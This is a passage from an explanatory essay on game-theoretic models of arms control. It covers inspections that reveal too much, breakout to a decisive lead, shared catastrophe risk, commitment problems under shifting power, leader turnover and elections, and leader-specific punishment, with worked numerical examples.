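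The state doesn't know how its rival will react. The rival may copy its last move exactly, go on building regardless, or reciprocate cautiously, with a smaller concession than the one it received. For example, if both have been adding ten missiles a year and the first state adds none, a cautious rival adds five. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies for the first state under different beliefs about which kind of rival it faced. They also gave the states a biased view of each other's moves, and remarked that a larger bias would have made this kind of bargaining almost impossible.

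In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States build 400 small single-warhead missiles but temporarily halve its existing forces. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth and put half its bombers in storage. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent. A gesture that large would be hard to misread, but it would put the country making it at a disadvantage if its rival intended to keep building.

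Some rivals do prefer an arms race to cooperation. In May 1955 Washington and Moscow were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but Evangelista argues in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) that American officials preferred the race. If he is right, neither forgiveness nor better intelligence would have produced cooperation.

### Inspections that reveal too much

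A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse because the same inspections would help an enemy attack them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm, and the other monitors it and offers it better terms in their disputes in return for restraint. The more open the first state is, the more likely the other is to catch it cheating. But openness may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors can learn where weapons are, how good they are and who guards the leader. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. They find similar results when both states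 can arm.

They test this against negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could rivals see enough without inspectors? | Perceived danger of inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes | Not relevant | Limits without inspections |
| Air and land forces, between the world wars | No | High | No agreement |
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ended 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not relevant | Limits without inspections |
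| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | High | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Low | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | High | No agreement, then war |

Warships were easy to monitor because they took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. Aircraft were harder, since factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors had already checked German forces under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain refused to accept inspections itself, partly because inspectors would have found how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

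Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved that office, his palaces or similar places. Many American officials concluded that he must be hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, find no evidence for another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had them. Even with inspections that posed less risk to Saddam, a promise of permanent restraint would have been hard to believe, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

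The missile talks of the 1980s show that the danger of inspections depends partly on how negotiators design them and partly on who judges the risk. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The later plan gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment, so the government's view of the risk changed even though the missiles had not changed much. This makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows that a treaty succeeded may be quicker to conclude that the danger was low.

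Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

Their theory suggests that agreements are most likely when they limit large objects that take a long time to make, rather than small ones with civilian uses, and when the relevant sites contain few other secrets. For example, inspectors can check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs at a few big plants, while a ban on turning the material into weapons might require access to many military bases. A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state has complied, provided both sides trust it to keep everything else secret and to keep spies out.

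### When one breach can settle the contest

The argument so far assumes that the victim can still retaliate after it discovers a breach. But a breakout (a secret or sudden advance that violates an agreement) may give one state a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other can no longer retaliate effectively. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) makes a similar point about models of reputation, noting that with the ultimate threat there is no next round.

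Suppose that a state which breaks out gets T in the first round. With probability q it then has a decisive lead and gets W in every later round, where W is greater than R. Otherwise the rival catches up in time, and both get P for ever. Breaking out is worth

T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P] / (1 − δ).

Comparing this with R/(1 − δ) and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the condition for restraint:

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P].

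As δ approaches 1, the first-round gain stops mattering and the condition becomes

q ≤ (R − P) / (W − P).

If W is 6, even an extremely patient state will break the agreement when it sees more than a one-in-four chance of winning outright.

| δ | Highest q at which restraint survives, with W = 6 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 24.7% |
| Approaching 1 | 25% |

Patience helps cooperation at first, but further increases in patience add almost nothing. In the ordinary repeated game, cheating brings a short gain and a lasting loss, so a state that cares more about the future gives more weight to the loss. But a decisive lead is a lasting gain, so greater patience increases both the value of winning and the loss from failing, and the balance between them depends on q. With these payoffs, a more patient state is more tempted to cheat once q is above one half. The limit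 also falls quickly as the prize grows, from one in ten when W is 12 to one in a hundred when W is 102.

A breakout's chance of success, q, depends on the response window, the time between detecting the breakout and its becoming decisive. If a breakout takes n rounds to succeed, the rival has a chance d of detecting it in each round, and detection always comes early enough to stop it, then q is (1 − d)ⁿ. To keep q at or below 1/4, d must be at least 75% if the breakout takes one round, 37% if it takes three and 13% if it takes ten. A short window therefore requires better monitoring than the first part of this section seemed to make necessary. If the rival needs several rounds to respond, detection in the last few rounds comes too late, so d must be higher still.

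States can also reduce q by keeping forces that would survive a breakout. In 1949 the scientific advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in effect argued that q was low, because America could still retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none. A few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side has a hundred.

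### A danger that both sides share

Now suppose that the race itself might destroy both states. Let c be the chance that a breakout and everything it sets off end in a catastrophe, after which each side gets 0 in every round. The condition for restraint becomes

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ(1 − c)[qW + (1 − q)P].

For very patient states, with the same payoffs as before, the highest tolerable q rises with c.

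| Chance of shared catastrophe | Highest q at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

At 50%, even a state certain to beat its rival prefers to hold back. Patience helps again, because the catastrophe is a lasting loss that winning does not prevent.

These figures depend on counting a catastrophe as 0, only one point worse than holding back alone. If it counts as −10, a state with an even chance of winning holds back once c reaches 7%, rather than the 25% in the table. A government that thinks its own scientists can avoid the catastrophe will act as if c were close to zero. The calculation also assumes that there will be no race unless this state starts one. If the rival is going to race anyway, holding back may do little to avoid the danger.

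### Why a stronger state cannot promise restraint

The same problem exists whenever power is shifting, even if nobody has cheated. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats it as a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell later developed the argument, showing that bargaining can fail when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can concede now would make up for what the declining state expects to lose.

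A simplified version with numbers shows why patience can make matters worse. Two states divide something worth 1 a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning the whole amount for ever if it fights now, and a 40% chance if it waits a year. War costs it 0.1 a year, so fighting now yields 0.5 a year on average and fighting later yields 0.3. The rising state can offer the whole 1 this year to keep the peace, but from next year it will offer only 0.3, because the declining state could then get no more by fighting.

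| δ | Value of fighting now | Value of accepting peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A declining state accepts this year's concession if it is impatient and attacks if it is patient. Both states might do better if the rising one could commit to concede 0.5 a year forever, but nobody can enforce that promise. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a domestic example from Colombia, where fighting between the two main parties resumed in the 1940s partly because the Conservatives feared that the Liberals would soon be popular enough to shut them out of power permanently.

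A dangerous technology can shift power between states, and a state that sees its rival approaching a decisive lead may attack before the rival gains it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Powell showed in 1993 that the costs of arming and the shifts in power it brings can explain such wars. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that such a war requires some secrecy. If the declining state could see every step its rival took, it could threaten a punishment that was certain to follow any arming, and the threat would deter the rival from arming.

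Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections were perfect and revealed nothing beyond compliance, two states could always reach an agreement, even over a weapon that one could acquire quickly and the other could counter only slowly. A state that cheated would be starting the same race it could have started without an agreement, and its rival would see it from the first day. In the decisive-lead condition, a breakout would then be worth no more than an open race, so restraint would hold as long as each side preferred the agreement to that race.

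However, a state that expects to win an open race may not prefer equal restraint. It would need better terms than its rival for as long as it could still start the race, and the rival would have to accept them. The agreement would also need near-perfect inspections that expose nothing beyond what they are meant to check, and states have rarely managed to design such inspections.

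## How an expected change of government affects today's choice

### A steady risk of a hostile successor

A promise of restraint can also fail because the government that made it loses power. Suppose two states are keeping an agreement under grim trigger. Between one round and the next, a hostile successor takes office in one of them with probability μ and ends cooperation for good. Both states build from then on, even though neither has cheated.

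An open race gives each side P in every round anyway, so it is simplest to count what a state gets on top of that. Holding back earns an extra R − P now, and earns it again next round if the agreement is still alive, which has probability 1 − μ. Over the whole future the extra is worth

(R − P) / [1 − δ(1 − μ)].

Cheating earns an extra T − P once and nothing afterwards. Holding back is therefore at least as good when R − P ≥ (T − P)[1 − δ(1 − μ)], which rearranges to

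δ(1 − μ) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the ordinary grim-trigger condition with δ(1 − μ) in place of δ, because political risk lowers the effective δ like any other chance that the dealings will end. With the standing payoffs and δ = 0.9, restraint holds as long as μ is at most 4/9, or about 44% per round.

A state refrains from cheating because it would lose future cooperation, and it has less to lose if that cooperation may end anyway, whether through an election at home or a coup abroad. If the risks in the two states are independent, a 25% risk in each gives a 44% risk that cooperation ends, which uses up almost the whole margin. Even a very stable state can't offset the risk from an unstable partner.

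The calculation assumes that both sides start building at the same time, because everyone can see a change of government. If a hostile government abroad could build for one round while this state still held back, this state would get S in that round, and the limit would drop from 44% to 30%.

Slow detection does more damage. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, the condition becomes

[δ(1 − μ)]ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

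The highest tolerable risk per round is then 12% when k is 3, but only 1% when k is 6, because punishment comes late and the agreement may have already ended by then.

### Elections on a known date

Many governments are secure in office for years, until an election on a fixed date. Suppose an election follows every fourth round and brings in a hostile successor with probability h, with no risk of a change between elections. The payoffs and δ = 0.9 are the same as before.

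Let W be the value of the agreement at the start of a new term, over and above an open race. In the last round before the vote, holding back is worth 1 + 0.9(1 − h)W and cheating is worth 2, so restraint requires 0.9(1 − h)W to be at least 1. At the limit the two options are equal, which means the last round is worth exactly 2. Counting back to the start of the term gives

W = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + (0.729 × 2) = 4.168.

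So at the threshold, 1 − h = 1/(0.9 × 4.168), or about 0.27, and cooperation survives as long as the chance of a hostile successor at each election is no more than about 73%.

The next table adds back the value of an open race, which is 20. Cheating is worth 22 in any round.

| Chance of a hostile successor at each election | Value of holding back, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
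| 50% | 25.1 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| 73% | 24.2 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| 85% | 23.8 | 23.1 | 22.4 | 21.5 |

The risk of cheating is highest just before an election. A government that has just taken office can count on three more rounds of cooperation, which it would lose by cheating. By the fourth round, everything it could lose by cheating would come after the election. In the bottom row, a government benefits from cheating only in that last round, but both states can foresee this, so the agreement breaks down from the start.

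The agreement could survive a higher total risk of the government falling if that risk were spread evenly across the rounds. At the limit of 44% per round, the chance of getting through four rounds is (5/9)⁴, or just under 10%, so the total risk over four years could be about 90% without any single round exceeding the limit. On these numbers, a government that might fall on any day can be a better partner than one that can fall only on a fixed date, even if the first is more likely to fall.

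The 73% and 90% figures are high largely because cheating gains a state only one point under the standing payoffs. If an unexpected breakthrough raises T to 10 for only the round before an election, the highest tolerable chance of a hostile successor falls from 73% to 9%.

The analysis so far assumes that cooperation, once ended, never resumes. But a hostile government might only suspend the agreement, and the other side could resume it with a later, friendlier government. In that case, if a hostile government has at least a 19% chance of losing each later election, today's government still has reason to show restraint even when the next one is certain to be hostile, because cooperation is delayed instead of lost. However, the other side has to treat a suspension differently from a breach. If it resumed cooperation with every new government regardless of what the previous one had done, a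 government in its last year could cheat without its country facing any penalty after the election.

### Leaders with nothing left to win

So far the players have been states, which value the future whoever governs, but a leader may care only about payoffs during their own time in office. If that leader cannot run again, they face a known last round, and restraint can unravel from that round back through the whole term, no matter how patient the country is.

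With no risk of a hostile successor, a leader needs only a little concern for the country's future to resist cheating in the last round. At δ = 0.9, cheating gains 1 and reduces the country's later payoffs by 9, so a leader who gives later payoffs at least one-ninth (about 11%) of the weight of present ones will hold back. A 50% chance of a hostile successor at each election reduces the later loss to 2.3, and the leader then has to give later payoffs a weight of at least 43%.

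Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, study a milder version of the problem. Their leaders go on caring about their country after they leave, but they also enjoy being in office, which is worth Z a round, and they count only part of what a war costs their citizens. Voters are likelier to re-elect a leader who has kept the peace. If voters always re-elect peaceful leaders and always dismiss aggressive ones, the threshold for δ becomes

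(T − R) / (T − P + Z),

with the payoffs as the leader sees them. With the standing payoffs and Z = 2, that is one quarter instead of one half. For a leader in a final term the threshold goes back to one half. It is the same as for an autocrat who can never lose office, since neither can affect their hold on power by behaving well. Peace takes two, so one such leader is enough to raise the threshold for the pair.

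The model came after the evidence, so the fit between them is not an independent test. In an earlier study of 177 countries since 1816, the same three economists found that pairs of democracies fought less than other pairs, except when at least one leader faced a binding term limit. Democratic pairs with a term-limited leader were as prone to conflict as pairs that included an autocracy. Where leaders could serve two terms, conflict was more likely in the second term.

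Kurt Gaubatz, whose 1991 study Conconi and colleagues cite, found that democracies start conflicts early in the electoral cycle. This seems to conflict with the election example, where the temptation to break an agreement is greatest just before the vote. An approaching election makes the agreement's future less certain, which strengthens that temptation, but it also gives a leader who wants to win a reason to avoid anything voters dislike. The fear of losing votes probably does less to protect an arms agreement than to prevent a war, because voters will almost certainly notice a war but may never hear of a secret weapons programme, and some would approve of the programme if they did.

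Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, show that leaders who can be re-elected can find it easier to cooperate than leaders who stay in office permanently, because they risk losing office. But when voters remember mainly recent events, leaders may collude to get each other re-elected, and then term limits may help.

### Terms that overlap

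Cooperation is possible even between leaders who care only about their own term, provided they don't all leave office at the same time. In this example, every leader serves four rounds, and State B's leaders take office two rounds after State A's. By custom, a departing leader may build in their last round, and the other side tolerates this. Any other departure from the pattern starts a permanent open race. The table covers one leader of State A, with δ = 0.9.

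| Round of A's term | What happens | A's payoff | Rest of term if A follows the custom | Rest of term if A departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both hold back | 3 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 | B's departing leader builds, A holds back | 1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | Both hold back | 3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 4 | A builds, B's new leader holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A's leader never gains by departing from the custom. Leaders earn the free last round by behaving well earlier, much as workers earn a pension. If both leaders left office at the same time, neither would have any reason to grant the other a free last round, and the agreement would unravel as usual.

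In round 2, A's leader is supposed to accept the worst payoff in the game. B's leader is about to leave office, so if A builds instead, the punishment has to come from a successor who was not in office at the time. If new leaders ignore what happened before they took office, A's leader gains a point by building in round 2. Departing leaders also lose their pension, so they have nothing to protect in their third round and cheat then too. Overlapping terms therefore help only if successors know the history and are willing to act on it.

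Economists worked this out for organisations in general. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that outlives its members, and that it can make sense to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for such games, showing that players can get close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the overlaps between them are long enough. Salant (1991), in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, and Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, studied the same class of games. The custom in the table resembles the "seniority equilibrium" in Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking*, where members contribute until a certain age and then stop.

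As with the ordinary folk theorem, people may still fail to find the cooperative outcome. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), people played a simple game of this kind and also wrote out strategies for it, but they failed to use its structure to cooperate.

Unlike people in a laboratory, governments have archives and permanent officials who brief each new leader, but memory is still a difficulty. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, examine organisations in which newcomers have not witnessed anything that happened before they joined. A new president is in much the same position, and may distrust the officials who supply the history. The custom is also a poor fit for the most dangerous technologies. One free round of building does little harm if only a year's missile budget is involved, but it could be ruinous if a single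 round is enough to gain a decisive lead.

### Parties that take turns in office

Political parties usually outlast their leaders, so they have a longer horizon. The chance of a hostile successor may therefore depend on a second repeated game, between the parties within a country. The economist Alberto Alesina published a model of such a game in 1988. Two parties want different policies and compete in one election after another. Voters know what each party wants, so in a single election nobody believes a promise of moderation, and the winner carries out its favourite policy. Over many elections, the parties can do better by compromising, because both dislike big swings in policy. Each may keep to the compromise for fear that, if it doesn't, the other will abandon it too when it next wins.

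An invented example shows how this might apply to an arms agreement. Policy runs from 0, complete restraint, to 1, an unlimited build-up. One party favours 0 and the other favours 1. A party's loss in each term is the square of the policy's distance from its favourite. Without a compromise, a party's loss is 0 in office and 1 in opposition. A compromise halfway gives each party a loss of 1/4 in every term.

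A governing party that breaks the compromise immediately reduces its loss by 1/4. If it wins half of all elections, its average loss then rises from 1/4 to 1/2 in every later term. It will keep the compromise if its discount factor from one term to the next is at least 1/2. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 is about 0.66 over a four-year term, which is high enough for the compromise to hold.

The compromise stops holding when one party becomes too strong. With the same δ, a party that expects to win more than about 62% of elections does better by imposing its own policy when in office and accepting its opponent's policy when it occasionally loses. To survive, the compromise would have to move towards the stronger party. A foreign government that wants to know how long an agreement will last should therefore consider both how likely the opposition is to win and whether it could accept the terms.

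### Trust when intentions can change unseen

Unlike an election, a change in a government's intentions can be invisible, for instance when one faction quietly becomes dominant. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, models this with households that decide in each period whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government always takes a moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can take the same tax or confiscate everything. Households can't see which type they face, and each period there is a small chance that the type has changed.

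Phelan shows that a patient opportunist will not imitate the trustworthy type forever if types can change, however unlikely the change is. If types never changed, it would, because one betrayal would expose it permanently. When types can change, if households expected opportunists always to behave well, they would go on trusting even after a betrayal, so opportunists would lose nothing by betraying them and would do so. If households instead expected opportunists always to betray, a single honest period would be convincing evidence of a trustworthy government. Just after a betrayal, when hardly anyone is producing and there is little to take, an opportunist could gain that reputation by giving up very little. Neither expectation would prove correct, so for a while after a betrayal the opportunist chooses at random whether to betray again.

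The figures below come from applying Phelan's formulas to an invented case. In this case, households produce if the chance of confiscation is at most 50%, each type has a 5% chance per period of turning into the other, the tax is 40%, and δ is 0.9.

| Honest periods since the last betrayal | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance of betrayal, as households see it |
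|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 100% | 41% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 100% | 5% |

Trust returns gradually, and governments that have betrayed recently are the most likely to do it again. In the bottom two rows, where every household produces, an opportunistic government is certain to confiscate. The chance of confiscation looks small there only because households think they probably have the other type of government. Years of compliance are weaker evidence of good intentions than they seem, because an opportunist would also comply until there was enough to gain.

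The random betrayals in Phelan's result may not carry over to rival states. The result concerns equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current belief about the government, which rules out threats like grim trigger. When strategies can depend on the past, there is another equilibrium in which a sufficiently patient opportunist eventually behaves well. Anonymous households would struggle to coordinate on that, but a rival state is a single player and can make such a threat much more easily. The slow recovery of trust seems more general, because it comes from how people learn about something they cannot see.

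### The turnover trap

A visible change of leader raises a different doubt, about how willing the newcomer is to fight, which political scientists call resolve. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) analyses crisis bargaining between states whose successive leaders differ in resolve, when only the leaders themselves know how resolved they are. A new leader gains from looking tough, because rivals will then offer better terms for years to come. Leaders with little resolve therefore have reason to bluff. Rivals know this, so they discount the tough talk and push harder to find out whether it is real. Both the bluffing and the pushing make war more likely, even though both sides would rather avoid it.

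The bluff is worthwhile only if the leader will stay in office long enough to benefit from the reputation, and it can work only if rivals don't already know what the leader is like. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, use these two conditions to predict which changes of leader are dangerous.

| New leader | Do rivals know the leader's resolve? | Is the leader likely to last? | Trap expected? |
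|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat from the predecessor's coalition | Largely | Yes | No |
| Democrat from a different coalition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autocrat from the predecessor's coalition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autocrat who overthrew the old coalition | No | Doubtful | No |

An autocrat who has just seized power is often busy with enemies at home, and rivals may see little point in testing someone who could soon be gone. An heir is more secure. This may help explain the two rows for autocrats, which may seem the wrong way round because a coup looks more alarming than an orderly succession. In Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, Licht explains that an autocratic heir, unlike a democratic one, does not have to serve the same constituencies as the predecessor, so the predecessor's record is a poor guide to what the heir will do. Its example is Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria in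 2000 with a reputation as a genteel, Western-educated doctor and later proved willing to wage war.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on rival states from 1918 to 2007. They found that disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for the two types they had identified as dangerous. This fits the idea that rivals gradually learn what a leader will do. But the test covers only escalation in disputes, and a government that is quick to threaten its rivals may still keep its arms agreements. The timing is still relevant to those agreements. A new leader who wants to look tough may fear that honouring a predecessor's concessions will seem weak, so the months after a change of government can be risky for an agreement even when the new leader has no objection to its terms.

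An expected change of leader can also make today's government more patient. Schub (2020), in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace*, considers a state that has to keep spending heavily on weapons to deter a rival. If the rival's leader looks permanent, the state may decide that war is cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. If the leader may soon go, waiting is more attractive because the successor might be less of a threat. Schub finds this pattern in data on military spending and the outbreak of war between rivals. An expected change of leader can therefore weaken a working agreement if the other state expects a worse successor, or make a bad peace easier to bear if it expects a better one.

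## Punishing the leader instead of the country

Under grim trigger, other countries keep punishing a country for a breach long after the government responsible has left office. American presidents often say that their quarrel is with a country's leaders and not its people, as Bill Clinton did when he sent bombers against Yugoslavia in March 1999. Woodrow Wilson said much the same about Germany in 1917. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), McGillivray and Smith took this distinction literally and worked out what would follow from leader-specific punishment, in which governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while that leader holds office.

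### Leaders play, then citizens choose

In each round of the model, the leaders of the two states first play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The citizens of each state then see what happened and either keep their leader or replace them. Replacing a leader lowers the citizens' payoff by K, which is small where voters need only choose another candidate and large where removing a ruler takes an uprising or a civil war. Leaders receive the same payoffs as their citizens, plus Ψ (psi) for every round in office. A leader who loses office never returns.

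Both leaders follow a version of grim trigger. A leader cheats by building while the other side holds back. Each leader holds back as long as neither of the two leaders now in office has ever cheated, and builds otherwise. Citizens keep a leader who has never cheated and replace one who has. Building to punish cheating doesn't count as cheating.

A record of cheating belongs to the individual leader, and it counts against them no matter which foreign leader they cheated. *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) gives the example of Fidel Castro, who nationalised American property in Cuba while Eisenhower was president. Every later American administration treated Castro as someone who had cheated.

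Suppose State A's leader has just cheated. If the citizens keep this leader, State B will build in every later round, which leaves them with δP/(1 − δ). If they replace the leader, they pay K once and cooperation resumes, which is worth δR/(1 − δ) − K. They replace the leader when

K ≤ (R − P)δ / (1 − δ).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and δ = 0.9, keeping a leader who cheated is worth 18 to the citizens, and replacing that leader is worth 27 − K. The citizens therefore gain from replacing the leader if K is less than 9. McGillivray and Smith call leaders accountable when K is below this limit.

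An accountable leader who always holds back gets (R + Ψ)/(1 − δ). One who cheats gets T + Ψ now, loses office, and then receives R in every later round as an ordinary citizen, because the successor restores cooperation. That is worth T + Ψ + δR/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T + Ψ − R).

If Ψ is 10, the threshold with the standing payoffs is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1/2 under ordinary grim trigger. The threshold is lower than the ordinary one whenever Ψ exceeds R − P, meaning that a round in office is worth more to the leader than the difference between a round of restraint and a round of arms racing, as it is for most politicians.

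The arrangement works only if both leaders are accountable, because it requires restraint from both. If removing a leader would harm citizens more than it helped them, that leader gets Ψ every round with or without cheating, so Ψ drops out of the comparison and the threshold goes back to 1/2.

### Why citizens would punish a breach they wanted

"Audience cost" is political scientists' term for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for breaking a commitment. Many theories assume that citizens impose this penalty without explaining why they would, even though a breach that brings in T benefits them too. In McGillivray and Smith's model, citizens remove a leader who cheats because doing so restores cooperation, not because the breach angers them. If the other state were punishing the whole country, a new leader wouldn't restore cooperation, so citizens would have no reason to incur K to install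 one.

If K is less than T − R, citizens do best when their leader breaks the agreement, brings in T and then loses the job. The leader refuses to cheat because it would mean losing the job. Citizens might promise to compensate the leader afterwards, but they would have no reason to keep that promise, and the other state would stop cooperating if it expected such a deal.

The threshold of 1/11 is harder to reach than it looks, because the citizens' condition has to hold at the same δ.

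| δ | Most that citizens will pay to replace a cheat |
|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Impatient citizens put little value on future cooperation, so they won't give up much to restore it. At δ = 1/11, they would replace a leader only if they lost almost nothing by doing so. If they lose one point or more, they replace the leader only when δ is at least one half, and ordinary grim trigger would also work then. Leader-specific punishment therefore lowers the δ needed for cooperation only when K, the loss from replacing a leader, is below T − R. Citizens would then like their leader to cheat, so any agreement it saves depends on leaders believing that voters will remove them from office for a popular decision.

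Voters do sometimes seem to punish leaders for breaking international agreements. McGillivray and Smith suggest the example of John Major, the British prime minister who took Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system for keeping exchange rates stable, in September 1992. Support for his party fell by about 15 points and stayed behind Labour's, although the economy did well and his party's position on Europe was more popular. But voters may simply have concluded that the government was incompetent. If the theory is right, clear cases will always be scarce, because leaders who expect to lose office for breaking an agreement won't break it.

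### The fresh start and its price

Punishing only the leader also leaves the victim with little temptation to forgive a breach, if citizens can quickly replace the leader who cheated. The victim will soon cooperate with a successor, so it gains little by accepting the cheat's apology.

Relations stay bad for much longer when the leader who cheated is entrenched. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. The break lasted eight years. When Hussein died in February 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered his son Abdullah money and trade, although there was little sign that he would change Jordan's policies. According to McGillivray and Smith, the average autocrat lasts 5.69 years in office, so most punishments of this kind would end within a decade, though Castro's lasted far longer.

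An entrenched leader has no reason to make amends. If punishment lasted as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, he would gain nothing by giving up his weapons. A milder rule could let leaders end the punishment through good behaviour. But citizens who expect their leader to be forgiven have less reason to take on the burden of replacing him, so the milder rule also weakens the threat to the leader's job.

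McGillivray and Smith claim that leader-specific punishment never does worse at promoting cooperation than punishing the whole country. This is true in their model, where leaders lose office only for cheating. Real leaders also die, lose elections and reach term limits. Suppose that an honest leader survives each round with probability w, while a cheat is certain to lose office. The leader's condition becomes

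δw ≥ (T − R) / (T + Ψ − R).

At δ = 0.9 and Ψ = 10, a leader needs only a just over 10% chance of staying in office (w) to be deterred, so even quite insecure leaders will hold back. Nothing deters a leader who is certain to leave after this round (w = 0), because the successor starts with a clean record. Punishing the country instead would deter a departing leader who cared even a little about its future.

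### False alarms and partial restraint

The original model assumes that everyone sees every breach and that a state either cooperates fully or doesn't cooperate at all. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) drops both assumptions. In its model, signals are noisy and leaders choose how far to cooperate. Citizens still remove leaders caught cheating if they would lose less by replacing the leader than by losing cooperation. Leaders who are easy to replace can therefore promise deeper and more reliable cooperation.

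A simplified version with numbers shows why noise does less harm here. As before, let d be the chance of an alarm when a leader cheats and e the chance of a false alarm. The other state refuses to deal with any leader who sets off an alarm, guilty or not, and the citizens replace that leader before the next round. A leader who would otherwise stay in office holds back when

δ(d − e)Ψ / [1 − δ(1 − e)] ≥ T − R.

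When monitoring is so cautious that it catches a cheat only 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, no arms race is long enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9 and with the standing payoffs. The threat of dismissing the leader does deter it if the leader values each round in office at 1.13 or more. A false alarm then lowers the country's payoff by K, whereas under a country-wide punishment it would bring years of building.

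Removing a leader over a false alarm is unfair to an innocent leader, and it gives foreign governments a dangerous power. A rival that dislikes a particular president could claim to have detected a breach so that voters remove that president. False alarms also do little harm only if the leader is replaced quickly. If citizens have to wait three years for an election, both states spend those years in an arms race.

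When states can restrain themselves partially, punishing the leader can make deeper cuts stable, as another invented example shows. Each state cuts its weapons programme by some amount c between 0 and 10. This raises its rival's payoff by c and lowers its own by c²/10, so each gains c − c²/10 when both cut equally. The best equal cut is 5, which gives each state 2.5 a round. Under ordinary grim trigger, the deepest stable cut is 10δ, or only 3 when δ is 0.3. With leader-specific punishment and Ψ = 10, a cut of 5 is stable even at that δ, because a leader who cheated would gain 2.5 but lose future time in office worth 4.3.

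The citizens have to cooperate too, and they will give up at most 1.1 to replace a leader who breaks this agreement. If the agreed cut were only 1, they would give up no more than 0.4, because voters have little reason to punish a leader for breaking a treaty that did almost nothing for them. McGillivray and Smith, following George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, note that states will comply perfectly with a treaty that only requires what they would have done anyway, so a good compliance record is weak evidence that the treaty produced much restraint.

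### Rival parties at home

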